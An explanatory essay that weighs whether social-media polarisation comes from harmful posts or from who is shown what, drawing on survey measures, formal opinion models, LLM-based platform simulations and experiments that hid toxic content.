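# Does political polarisation come from harmful content or from who is shown what?

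## The two explanations and how polarisation is measured

Political polarisation is the division of a society into political camps that disagree with, dislike or distrust one another. In the United States, the most studied country, survey measures of it have risen over several decades. During the later part of that rise, people got more and more of their political news and argument through online platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). Researchers disagree about how much the platforms contributed to the rise, and how they did so.

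People who hold the platforms responsible tend to give one of two explanations. The content explanation is that platforms leave up too many harmful posts, meaning posts classed as hateful, toxic, false or antidemocratic by a platform's rules or by a researcher's classifier (software that sorts posts into categories). The definition varies from study to study. The distribution explanation is that platforms systematically show different information to different people, so that political camps would drift apart even if every post were acceptable. Better moderation should reduce polarisation if the content explanation is right, but if the distribution explanation is right, a platform could delete every harmful post and leave the cause in place.

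Gupta, Kozlowska and Than (2022) state the distribution explanation directly in *The Golden Circle*. Polarisation, they write, comes not necessarily from a failure to remove harmful content but from "the patterns of information that are systematically served to some and not others". Their paper is a short conceptual framework for content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a platform takes down or restricts, and it contains no data. They list six harms, blaming radicalisation and online harassment on posts that nobody detected or took down, but treating polarisation as the exception. They attribute polarisation to echo chambers, where users see more and more of what they already tend to engage with, until each side mistrusts the other and the two no longer agree on basic facts.

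They cite one source for the sentence itself, a 2014 conference paper by Liao and Fu on reducing the echo chamber effect by labelling where commenters stand. Liao (2016), in *Designing Technologies for Exposure to Diverse Opinions*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty-two people in Illinois browsed a prototype discussion site in a lab, covering six controversial topics such as whether drug companies should advertise prescription medicines to the public. Each topic had 32 invented commenters, shown in random order, with eight in each of four groups ranging from strongly for to strongly against. Half the participants also saw a coloured bar beside each commenter showing which side the commenter took and how strongly.

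Liao then counted how many agreeing and how many opposing commenters each participant opened. The bars cut the surplus of agreeing over opposing commenters by about half a commenter per topic, out of roughly five opened. The effect came from participants who had said they wanted to learn the truth about the topic, and they also learned more of the other side's arguments. Liao found no significant change in attitudes, possibly because the before and after questionnaires were so close together.

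This is a respectable small study, but it does not test the claim it is cited for. The site showed every participant the same commenters and had no ranking algorithm, so participants did all the selecting themselves. Liao also did not measure hostility between parties. For the echo chamber, Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Bail and colleagues (2018), *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, which fits poorly with the idea that seeing a wider mix of views would calm people down. The claim by Gupta and colleagues is best read as a hypothesis.

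### What surveys measure

"Polarisation" can mean at least two things. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the opposing party's supporters, together with warmth towards one's own. Issue polarisation is the distance between the policy opinions of opposing political groups. The two do not always occur together. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* points out that two people can hold nearly the same views on taxes or immigration and still regard each other as a threat. Gupta and colleagues combine the two, referring to both mistrust and different versions of the truth.

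The standard measure of affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks how warmly a respondent feels towards a group, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) degrees. The longest series comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of US voters. In the ANES wording, given in Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), ratings above 50 mean that the respondent feels favourable and warm, ratings below 50 mean the reverse, and 50 means neither.

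Researchers usually subtract a respondent's rating of the other party from their rating of their own. A respondent who gives their own party 70 degrees and the other party 20 has a score of 50, and the country's affective polarisation is the average score. Where there are more than two parties, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, weight each rival party by its number of supporters. If the same respondent also gives 60 degrees to a third party with a third as many supporters as the main rival, the gap of 50 counts for three quarters and the gap of 10 for one quarter, so the score falls to 40. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) notes that some researchers leave out warmth towards one's own side and measure only dislike of the other.

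The choice of measure matters less in the United States because only warmth towards the other party has changed much. By the University of Arizona's figures, Americans' warmth towards their own party was 70.7 degrees in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024, while their warmth towards the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6, or about 0.6 degrees a year. Boxell and colleagues, who use a somewhat different sample that ends in 2020, find that warmth towards the other party fell by 0.62 degrees a year and the gap between the two ratings grew by 0.56 degrees a year.

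This annual drift is a useful comparison for experimental results. If an intervention warms people towards the other party by 2 degrees, its effect is the same size as a little over three years of drift. Some studies report their effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. In 1978 the SD of the gap was 26.7 points, so an effect of 0.1 SD on that scale is about 2.7 points, or nearly five years of the US trend.

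The measure is rough, partly because people are franker without an interviewer. According to Good Authority, self-completed questionnaires give ratings of the opposing party 6 to 8 degrees lower than interviews do, and the ANES has moved towards self-completion. In interviews alone, the rating fell from 48 in 1978 to 26 in 2024, just under half a degree a year. Tyler and Iyengar (2024), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, concluded that the change of method had inflated the trend but that the growth in dislike was real.

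Ratings are also hard to compare when questions ask about different groups. The ANES now asks about "the Democratic Party" and "the Republican Party", which may lead respondents to think of leaders and activists, whereas an experimenter may ask about ordinary supporters. A cool rating is not the same as hatred. Expressing an effect as years of change compares only sizes, so a 2-degree shift that fades within a fortnight has not reversed three years of polarisation.

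Issue polarisation is harder to measure. The obvious method is to compare the average opinions of self-declared Democrats and Republicans, but Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) explain in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* how this can mislead. If conservative Democrats start calling themselves Republicans and liberal Republicans start calling themselves Democrats, the gap between the party averages grows even though nobody has changed their opinions. Political scientists call this sorting.

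Young and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring party labels. Their algorithm divides respondents into two clusters based only on their answers to policy questions. They then measure how far apart the clusters are, how much each cluster disagrees internally, and how equal the clusters are in size. Applied to ANES data, the method indicates that US issue polarisation rose between 1988 and 2024. The University of Cambridge's *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards* puts the increase at 64%, nearly all of it after 2008. Sorting also rose, so comparing party averages would have mixed the two.

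### How a platform builds a feed

Most large platforms use a ranking algorithm to select and order the posts in each user's feed. These algorithms usually rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning the clicks, replies, shares, likes and viewing time that the platform expects a post to produce. When Twitter published its code in 2023, Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, found a standard engagement-prediction system of the kind that most major platforms use. Platforms tune their feeds this way to capture attention that they can sell to advertisers, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute.

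A newer version of the code, which PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) dates to 20 January 2026, makes the steps fairly easy to follow. X first gathers a pool of available posts, some from accounts that the user follows and some from strangers. A model then estimates, for each post, the probability that this user will engage with it in various ways. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

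score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Finally the system filters the posts and puts them in order.

Some invented numbers illustrate why critics worry about the weights. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10, a pleasant post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. An insulting post with a 3% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.23, so it ranks higher. The formula doesn't measure hostility, but it favours hostile posts when they draw more replies. A chronological feed lists posts from followed accounts, newest first, without scoring them.

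A platform can intervene at different points in this process. Removal takes a post or account out of the pool, by taking it down or hiding it, so nobody in the treated group sees it. Demotion keeps the post available but moves it lower in the feed, where fewer people reach it. Rebalancing changes the mix of accounts that supply the posts, for example by showing fewer posts from like-minded sources (accounts whose politics match the user's) and more from cross-cutting sources (accounts whose politics oppose the user's). To rebalance a feed, a platform needs to know who wrote each post but not what it says.

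### Segregated exposure and amplification

Exposure is the content a user sees, out of everything on the platform. People who blame distribution for polarisation make two different claims about exposure, often together.

One claim is that opposing groups see different information, which can be called segregated exposure. Its best-known source is the internet activist Eli Pariser, whose book *The Filter Bubble* (2011) argued that personalised search and feeds surround each user with agreeable information. Pariser asked friends to search Google for "Egypt" and send him the results. The revolution then under way featured prominently on one friend's first page, while another's had no links to it. The journalist Jacob Weisberg tried something similar the same year with five people of differing politics and found only minor differences, none of which seemed to follow ideology. Both exercises are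 weak evidence and concerned search engines, but people came to apply the idea to feeds, and it has lasted. The sentence by Gupta and colleagues expresses the same idea, since "some and not others" describes a difference between groups.

The other claim is about amplification, which occurs when a ranking algorithm gives a kind of post more views than a stated baseline, such as a chronological feed, would give it. Suppose that hostile posts make up 5% of everybody's chronological feed and 10% of everybody's ranked feed. The algorithm has doubled the share of hostile posts that both camps see. This can happen without any bubble, and two groups could also live in sealed bubbles full of courteous posts. Sealed bubbles seem likely to produce disagreement about facts, and extra hostility seems likely to produce dislike, but that is a guess until somebody measures it.

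The two explanations can overlap in real feeds. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of a For You feed, the algorithm amplified toxic posts by 80.3% for left-leaning users and had no significant effect for right-leaning ones. This is both amplification of harmful content and a difference in what each group is shown. Reducing one problem might also make the other worse. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see, instead of by predicted engagement, made angry and partisan posts less common but may have strengthened echo chambers. Both findings describe what feeds contain, and neither alone establishes an effect on polarisation.

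### A worked example

Suppose a user reads exactly ten posts a day. Five come from like-minded sources, two from cross-cutting sources and three from accounts that are neither. One of the five like-minded posts is hostile to the other party. These numbers are made up, but roughly half the posts that Facebook users in the United States saw in 2020 came from like-minded sources.

Suppose that when the platform removes or demotes a post, it fills the gap with the next post in line, a polite one from another like-minded source. To rebalance the feed, it instead swaps two like-minded posts for two polite cross-cutting ones, choosing which two to replace without looking at what they say.

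| Intervention | Hostile share of the ten posts | Like-minded share of the ten posts | Hostile post still on the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | Yes |
| Removal | 0% | 50% | No |
| Rebalancing | 6% on average | 30% | Yes |
| Demotion | 0% | 50% | Yes, further down the feed |

The average hostile share falls to 6% because the two discarded posts include the hostile one on two days out of five. Rebalancing is supposed to test segregated exposure, but it also unintentionally changes how much hostility the user sees. If one in five of the new cross-cutting posts is hostile too, the average returns to 10%, and some of that hostility now attacks the user's own party. To test segregated exposure cleanly, a researcher would have to change the like-minded share and hold the hostile share fixed.

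Removal and demotion have identical figures in the two middle columns. For a user who stops at ten posts they are the same treatment, so answers to a thermometer question at the end of the week could not distinguish them. They differ for a user who scrolls to the fortieth post, a reader who visits the author's page, and the author, who can still speak under demotion. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested demotion. The experiment demoted posts that express antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA posts, which a language model scores on eight factors), so that participants who scrolled far enough still saw them.

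If demotion reduces partisan dislike, advocates of both explanations can cite the result as support. Those who blame content can say that the researchers selected posts for their content, and that dislike fell when people saw fewer of them. Those who blame distribution can say that no posts were removed and only the ranking changed. Both descriptions are accurate, since demotion changes distribution on the basis of content. In this example, demotion leaves the like-minded share at 50%, so its success would not be evidence for Pariser's bubble.

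Whether an experiment that demotes hostile posts is evidence against the ranking algorithm depends on where those posts would appear in a chronological feed. If a post would have been twenty-fifth and predicted engagement lifted it into the top ten, demotion merely undoes that amplification. If it would have been in the top ten anyway, because the user follows the person who wrote it, then the algorithm did not put it there, and the experiment shows that a feed can be made less hostile than the one the user's own choices would produce.

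## Models in which true, harmless information polarises

A small calculation settles whether the distribution explanation could work at all. Suppose two views, A and B, start out equally likely, and there are ten relevant facts, all true and independent of one another. Five favour A and five favour B, and each doubles the odds of the view it favours. Three people read about the matter.

| Reader | Facts seen for A | Facts seen for B | Odds of A to B | Belief in A |
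|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all ten | 5 | 5 | 32 to 32, or even | 50% |
| Has a feed that leans to A | 4 | 1 | 16 to 2, or 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Has a feed that leans to B | 1 | 4 | 2 to 16, or 1 to 8 | 11% |

The last two readers are now 78 points apart. Neither has read anything false or hostile, so a moderator would find nothing to remove. Showing each the five facts they missed would bring both back to 50%.

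The calculation's weak point is its assumption that both readers treat their five facts as a fair sample. A reader who knew that the feed always picks four facts for A and one for B, whichever view is right, would learn nothing from that mixture and would stay at 50%. Selective distribution drives these readers apart only because they fail to correct for the selection.

### Friends who share only one side

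Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti (2023) derive this result formally in *Learning from Shared News*. In their model, people want to know which of two states of the world is true, for example whether the effects of global warming have begun. In each period a person may receive a news item, which points to the true state with a fixed probability between 50% and 100%. People can pass their news on to friends or keep it to themselves, but they cannot invent or alter it. "Normal" friends pass on everything, while "dogmatic" friends pass on only news that favours their side. Everyone knows which friends are dogmatic, and the normal people all start with the same belief.

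Readers who reason correctly eventually learn the truth, even when dogmatic friends share only news that supports their own views. These readers recognise that a friend's silence may mean the friend received opposing news and withheld it. Bowen and colleagues therefore assume that readers underestimate how often their friends receive news, and so attribute too much of the silence to a lack of news.

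In an extreme case, a reader has four friends who share only news supporting A and one who shares only news supporting B. The reader infers nothing when a friend shares nothing. Everyone, including the reader, gets one news item per period. B is true, and each item is right two thirds of the time, so it doubles the odds of the side it supports. On average, the four A-friends pass on 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 items for A, and the B-friend passes on 0.67 for B. The reader's own news adds 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B. The reader therefore sees an average of 1.67 items for A and 1.33 for B each period, and grows certain of A, which is false. If the news is right 80% of the time, the totals become 1.0 for A and 1.6 for B, and the reader learns the truth.

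In this example the cut-off between the two outcomes is 5/7, or about 71%. Bowen and colleagues prove that every reader with a lopsided set of dogmatic friends has such a cut-off. Below it, the reader becomes certain of whatever most of those friends favour, whether or not it is true. The cut-off is higher when the set is more lopsided or the reader's mistake is larger, and lower when the reader has more normal friends.

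They stress that even a minor mistake can be enough. That is correct, but a minor mistake leads readers astray only within a very narrow range of news quality. In their main simulation, readers underestimate the flow of news to their friends by a tenth, and have 24 dogmatic friends on one side, 16 on the other and 16 normal friends. Under the model's updating rule, those numbers put the cut-off at roughly 50.7%, so readers go wrong only if each item of news is barely more accurate than a coin toss. Beliefs still diverge because the simulation runs for 300 periods and the tiny errors add up. Even readers who ignored silence completely would go wrong only below about 55%. The four-to-one feed in the ten-fact example is much more lopsided, and needs to be for its readers to polarise.

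There is decent evidence that people make the mistake of taking selected information at face value. In a laboratory experiment by Enke (2020), one of several that Bowen and colleagues review, many subjects did so even though they knew the exact selection rule from the outset, and reminders reduced the error without eliminating it. It is less clear whether people would keep making this mistake for years about sources they know well. *Learning News Bias* (2023) models a voter who judges unfamiliar outlets by comparing them with familiar ones and gradually works out every outlet's slant, so that the bias loses its effect. The effect persists if the voter holds a fixed wrong belief about some source.

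Bowen and colleagues also compare their model with Gallup surveys. In 1997, 46% of both Democrats and Republicans thought that the effects of global warming had begun; by 2021 the figures were 82% and 29%. In the simulation, everyone's circle of friends expands around 2011 to represent the growth of social media, and the figures end at about 80% for Democrats and 40% for Republicans. They chose the circle sizes and the news quality after looking at various simulations, so the resemblance illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

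Bowen and colleagues conclude that eliminating fake news and media bias would not be enough to reduce polarisation. Gupta and colleagues asserted much the same without a model. Removing false posts might still help in Bowen and colleagues' model by raising the average quality of news past people's cut-offs. But a modest improvement can increase polarisation if most people are wrong to begin with, because correcting some of them divides society more evenly.

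Rebalancing does better: with equal numbers of dogmatic friends on each side, readers always learn the truth in the long run. Having more friends in the same proportions makes things worse. News summaries can also help. If each item is right two thirds of the time, a summary of which way most of three items pointed is right 74% of the time, which is enough to correct the misled reader in the example above.

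These models all concern beliefs about facts, which are closer to issue polarisation than to affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other side. Bowen and colleagues explicitly exclude affective polarisation from their theory.

### Readers who weigh evidence unfairly

A balanced feed ends polarisation in that model because people read each item fairly. Dandekar, Goel and Lee drop that assumption in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (2012). They start from an older model by DeGroot, in which everyone holds an opinion between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of their own and their contacts' opinions. They prove that disagreement between contacts can never grow under this rule, however strongly people prefer like-minded company. Two groups with no contact between them might settle on different opinions, but neither would move outside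 the range of opinions it started with.

That result concerns only gaps between people who are connected, and the authors acknowledge that averaging can widen disagreement across a whole society when people are connected in certain ways. They also analysed three simple recommendation algorithms. One, which always recommends the item most relevant to the user, polarised even unbiased users, while the other two polarised only biased ones.

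To get polarisation from company alone, Dandekar and colleagues had to add biased assimilation, the tendency to accept agreeable evidence readily and pick holes in the rest. For one person reading a fixed mix of sources, the rule is

new x = (w·x + xᵇ·s) / (w + xᵇ·s + (1 − x)ᵇ·(1 − s))

where x is the person's support for a position, s is the average support for it among the sources, w is the weight on the old opinion, and b is the bias. With b = 0 this is plain averaging. Take a perfectly balanced mix (s = 0.5), w = 1, and two readers at 0.6 and 0.4. Without bias they move to 0.55 and 0.45. With b = 2 they move to 0.62 and 0.38, and if they keep reading the same balanced mix they end at 1 and 0.

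So an even-handed feed is not enough when bias is strong. At b = 2, a reader at 0.6 drifts towards 1 unless average support among the sources falls below 0.4, and for a reader at 0.9 it must fall below 0.1. Readers with b below 1 respond to balance and settle in the middle. Removing harmful content would change nothing in this model, because no source is false or abusive. According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), later modellers have added a backfire effect to biased assimilation, which would make rebalancing look even worse.

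### More mixing, more division

Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam went further and argued that platforms polarise people by bringing them together. He set out the model in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022). Komuro (2025), in *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics*, reused it to study the spread of disease, and describes the rules in detail:

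1. Each simulated person has a fixed party and several opinions that can change. The opinions start out random, so they have nothing to do with party.
2. At each step, one person considers a set of possible contacts. Some are neighbours and the rest come from anywhere in the network. The share from anywhere represents the influence of digital media.
3. The person picks one contact, favouring those who resemble them in party and opinions. A setting called homophily controls how strongly.
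4. The person copies one opinion on which the two differ.

The population can divide even though every encounter makes two people more alike. Polarisation here is the average agreement between members of the same party minus the average agreement between members of different parties. It is about 0 when opinions are unrelated to party, and 1 when each party is unanimous and the two parties share no opinions.

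The division comes from whom people can find to copy. Törnberg's example, in the university's press release *Social media polarizes politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022), is a Mississippi Republican who may have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. If people only have contact with their neighbours, the two Mississippians influence each other, and each place settles on its own mixture of views. Each national party keeps a variety of views, and people who vote differently still agree about many other things. When contacts come from the whole country, a Republican can nearly always find a fellow Republican who is a closer match. People then copy members of their own party until separate disagreements line up along party lines, which is another route to sorting.

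More distant contact raises polarisation only when homophily exceeds a critical level. Komuro set homophily so high that a person is about 10,000 times more likely to pick a given contact from their own party who shares two of their five opinions than one from the other party who shares three. Real users are surely less selective. In the rival model of *Attraction by pairwise coherence explains the emergence of ideological sorting* (2023), homophily alone did not produce sorting; the simulated people also had to favour allies whose opinions were politically consistent.

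Törnberg's mechanism is a distribution explanation, since everything depends on who encounters whom, but it contradicts the filter bubble explanation. The model contains no harmful content to remove, because every exchange is friendly imitation. In an interview with Hendrix (2022), in *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg said that Facebook had responded to criticism after 2016 by trying to create more contact across party lines, and that his findings suggest this could intensify conflict. The simulation does not test this directly, because it varies how far away contacts live, not which party they support. It more directly supports increasing local contact. The model also does not include dislike, so Törnberg relies on other research to link sorting to affective polarisation.

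### A model that runs on hostility

The nearest formal relative of the content explanation is a model by Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman (2025), *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*. Each simulated person belongs to one of two parties and makes a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to wear a mask. People want to match their own party and to differ from the other one:

push towards masks = α × (own-party contacts with masks − own-party contacts without) − β × (other-party contacts with masks − other-party contacts without)

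The contacts are shares of all the person's contacts, α is attachment to one's own party, and β is hostility to the other. In the simplest version, a person wears a mask if the push is positive and does not if it is negative.

Suppose the parties are the same size, everyone can see everyone, and 60% of each party wear masks. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.7, the push towards mask-wearing is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = +0.01, and eventually everybody wears a mask. Swapping the two values makes the push −0.01. Mask-wearing then falls to half in each party, where the slightest difference between the parties tips them into opposite choices. With no hostility, two parties that start out alike always end in agreement.

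Unequal party sizes make agreement harder. With an even mix of contacts, α/β has to exceed the ratio of the larger party to the smaller. If one party has 65% of the population, that ratio is 1.86, while α/β is only 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, so the majority adopts masks and the minority abandons them. If people instead give their own side a weight of 0.7 and the other side 0.3, the effective ratio becomes 0.56/0.21, or 2.67, and everybody agrees again. In this case, breaking up the echo chamber by rebalancing the feed would bring the polarisation back.

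Nettasinghe and colleagues do not model posts. They treat hostility as a property of people, so predicting the effect of removing hostile posts requires assuming that such posts raise β. Removal could then bring the parties to agree, but only if it lowered β past a threshold. In the 65% example with an even mix, β has to fall from 0.7 to below about 0.43, and lowering it to 0.5 would leave the final split unchanged. Cross-party contact also does much less damage in the model once hostility is low, which suggests reducing hostility before increasing contact.

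The model assumes dislike and derives party-line behaviour from it, so it cannot explain why dislike grew. The authors checked their equations on real friendship networks from Facebook and another service, Brightkite, and the simulations followed the theory closely. But they assigned the party labels and choices themselves, so the simulations test the mathematics and provide little evidence about how actual Democrats and Republicans behave.

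### Simulated platforms

These models have conflicting implications for rebalancing. It ends polarisation among the readers in Bowen and colleagues' model, fails when readers are strongly biased, and can divide parties that already dislike each other. Each conclusion follows from its model's assumptions, and only observation can show which assumptions fit the users of a real platform. The models' apparent agreement about removing harmful posts is no more informative, because three of the four contain no such posts. Those three show that polarisation could arise without harmful posts, but they can't show that harmful posts contribute nothing.

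Larooij and Törnberg (*Can We Fix Social Media?*, 2025) tried to avoid hand-written rules of behaviour by having language models play the users. The 500 artificial users had profiles based on respondents to the ANES, the survey behind the feeling-thermometer series. At each step a user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. Feeds held ten posts, five from followed accounts and five popular posts from strangers. After 10,000 steps, only about 8% of follows crossed political lines, a tenth of the users had at least three quarters of all followers, and strongly partisan users had slightly more followers than others.

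They then tried six changes to the platform, none of which removed content. Boosting posts from the other party, the closest thing to rebalancing, did almost nothing because users kept engaging with their own side. A chronological feed spread attention much more evenly but strengthened the link between extremity and influence. Promoting bridging content, which software selected for empathy and reasoning, weakened that link and raised cross-party follows to about 13%, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.

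The simulation records who follows and reposts whom. It does not measure dislike, and opinions in it do not change, so it is better evidence about segregated exposure and amplification than about polarisation itself. Larooij and Törnberg describe their interventions as more extreme than any commercial platform would accept, and treat the effects as upper limits. But the four changes to the feed altered only the five posts from strangers, not those from followed accounts, so a more thorough redesign might do more.

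The deeper doubt is whether language models behave like people. The main evidence that they do is that the simulation reproduces familiar patterns, including partisan echo chambers. But researchers dispute how common echo chambers are, and Törnberg himself said in 2022 that "we just aren't finding any echo chambers". A language model told to act as a conservative retired farmer may be drawing on what people write about such farmers. Two other language models gave similar results, but this is mild reassurance at best because they learned from much of the same kind of text. Conventional models can also produce clusters. *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* traces them to the way online life is organised in groups, even among users who tolerate a good deal of disagreement.

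*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), which has a co-author at Meta, includes a more convincing test, a comparison with human subjects. The researchers exposed 13,835 artificial users to real posts from X and tried three ways of increasing exposure to verified news. Moving news higher in the feed had the largest effect on engagement. They compared one of the three methods, adding news posts, with an experiment on people, and the effects were in the same direction and of similar size for a given dose. That is encouraging for predicting what people click on, but the comparison did not cover how they feel about the other party afterwards, which is harder to predict.

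## Studies that removed or hid harmful content

People who want platforms to take down more posts argue that polarisation grows through replies. Somebody reads an insult aimed at their party, gets angry and writes one back. Other readers see the exchange, decide that this is what the other side is like, and join in. Removing the first post would therefore also prevent the replies to it, and the replies to those. Rizzi and Stalinski (2025), in *Toxic Content and Engagement*, call this process the "chain of toxicity" and argue that hiding toxic posts breaks it.

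On the harmful-content account, seeing hostile posts makes people write hostile posts and dislike the other party. Studies of removal give decent support to the claim about writing but very little evidence about dislike, mostly because the researchers didn't ask about it.

### Hiding toxic posts from half of 742 users

The most informative experiment is in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025). In July 2022 the researchers recruited 742 people in the United States, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. The advertisements promised a prize draw or a report on the user's social media habits and did not mention toxicity. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks it hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391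 of them, while the other 351 saw their usual pages.

The extension used a classifier that predicts what share of human raters would call a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to be "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". It hid everything that scored above 0.3, or roughly three raters in ten, which is a low threshold. The score has little to do with politics, since a rude post about football counts as toxic but a polite post proposing to ignore an election result probably doesn't.

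When the extension hid a post, the next one moved up, usually within half a second. The platforms could not detect this and kept offering treated users feeds that were as toxic as before. The share of posts about politics barely changed. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of whether harmful content causes polarisation, because it removed only toxic posts and left the ranking algorithm unchanged.

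The extension hid 6.6% of the content the platforms would have shown. The average toxicity score of what treated users saw was 73% lower than in the control group. The extension worked only on computers, so it hid a smaller share of what participants would have seen across computers and phones. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate that share at about 4.4% on Twitter and 2.8% on Facebook.

| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic posts |
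|---|---|
| Index of engagement, all three platforms | Down 0.054 SD |
| Time on Facebook | Down 1.3 minutes a day (9%) |
| Advertisements seen on Facebook | Down 27% |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments on Facebook | Down 30% |
| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments on Twitter | Down 25% |
| Time on 38 related sites where the extension hid nothing | Up 1.8 minutes a day (22%) |
| Affective or issue polarisation | No data |

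Because engagement dropped, a platform that sells advertising might hesitate to do this voluntarily. Users spent most of the extra time elsewhere on other social media such as Reddit, so they may have seen some of the toxicity there that they avoided on the first site.

The results on users' own writing matter most for the content explanation. The extension did not alter what participants wrote, but their writing became less toxic by about 0.13 SD on both platforms. The effect was stronger among people who had previously seen more toxicity than the median user. There was no significant change on YouTube, where people mainly go to watch videos.

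Treated users may have become less hostile, or they may just have had fewer insults to answer. The final survey slightly favours the second explanation, because treated users rated seven toxic statements no differently from the control group, which gave no sign that their standards had shifted. But only about half the participants took that survey, and the team warns against treating its null results as definitive. If people merely answer in kind, removing toxic comments makes a platform more civil without changing users' opinion of the other party.

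People don't always write or share less hostility when they see less of it. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with random posts in an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like app in India. Exposure to toxic posts, defined as hateful posts about minorities, fell by 27%, but treated users shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. This result can't be compared directly with the previous experiment's, because random posts also changed everything else in the feed and total usage fell by 35%. Still, some users evidently like this material regardless of how much of it a platform shows them.

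Jiménez-Durán, writing in ProMarket, argues that hiding toxic posts could have a multiplier effect, since people who see less toxicity also post less of it for others to see. In the experiment, a 73% cut in the toxicity people saw came with a cut of about 27% in the toxicity of what they wrote. If the response is proportional, each 10% cut in the toxicity people see reduces the toxicity they write by about 3.8%. As a rough estimate, a platform that hid 30% of toxicity for everybody would then reduce exposure by about 41%, because people would write less of it and so see less in turn. This is probably the best quantitative case for stopping hostility at its source. The estimate assumes that several hundred heavy computer users resemble everybody else, and the experiment could not observe the multiplier directly, because hiding posts in 391 browsers has almost no effect on what the rest of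 Twitter writes.

None of this is evidence about polarisation. The final survey covered how much users would pay, or want to be paid, to keep the extension, along with their well-being and toxicity ratings, but not their feelings about the other party. The abstract of the latest revision by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, dated May 2026, lists effects on engagement, the toxicity of users' posts and time spent elsewhere, but no measure of polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues did measure polarisation in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), but they demoted posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity instead of removing them.

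### A direct test without published results

Some of the same researchers have since run an experiment that tests the content explanation. Its registration, *Social Media Toxicity and Political Attitudes* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), describes a browser extension that hides toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. The primary outcomes include affective polarisation, dehumanisation of the other party and support for partisan violence. The polarisation score is the average of two gaps between the parties, one in feeling-thermometer ratings of their members and one in how comfortable people would be having friends from each. The extension hides random posts for half the control group, which separates the effect of losing toxic posts from the effect of losing any posts.

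The trial's political results have not been published. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a mental health study that used the same participants and questionnaire. The researchers enrolled 1,394 people in two waves, during the 2024 US election campaign and in the summer of 2025, and analysed the 664 who had used the extension and answered the survey at six weeks. Toxic posts fell from 7.75% of what people saw to almost nothing. Symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 SD, and loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. Hiding random posts had no such effect.

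The political half of the trial may miss a small effect. The registered plan was to recruit about 2,600 people to detect a change of 0.1 SD. The mental-health estimate had a standard error of 0.05 SD, and an effect generally has to be about 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. If the polarisation score is about as precise, the trial could reliably detect an effect of 0.14 SD or more. Based on the 1978 spread of thermometer gaps, that is 3.7 points, or six to seven years of the US trend. A null result would therefore rule out a large effect of toxic posts but not a modest one.

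In the mental-health paper, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a language model to label the political side of each toxic post, counting an attack on one party as congenial to the other. Among posts with a recognisable side, most of those the extension hid were congenial to the user's own party. The typical hidden political post was therefore an ally attacking the other party, which complicates the account in which opponents insult users and users reply. Such posts could still teach people to dislike the other party, perhaps more effectively than abuse from opponents does, but by example rather than by provocation. Hiding them also makes the feed slightly less like-minded, so removing toxic posts can unintentionally change a feed's political mix.

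A cleaner feed also may not make readers see other people more kindly. Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate posts from a fictional platform. Those who saw only positive posts rated them as more hostile than did people who saw a mixture of positive and negative posts. Perhaps people judge a post's hostility by comparing it with whatever else they see. Participants rated posts, not political parties, so the study is a reason for caution more than a finding about polarisation.

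### Removing accounts and organisations

Platforms also remove people, which reaches every user at once, silences the author, and is usually public. Removal therefore has effects that quietly hiding a post doesn't. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues make this point about Donald Trump, whose account Twitter suspended in January 2021. His followers saw fewer of his posts and also knew that Twitter had punished him, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects.

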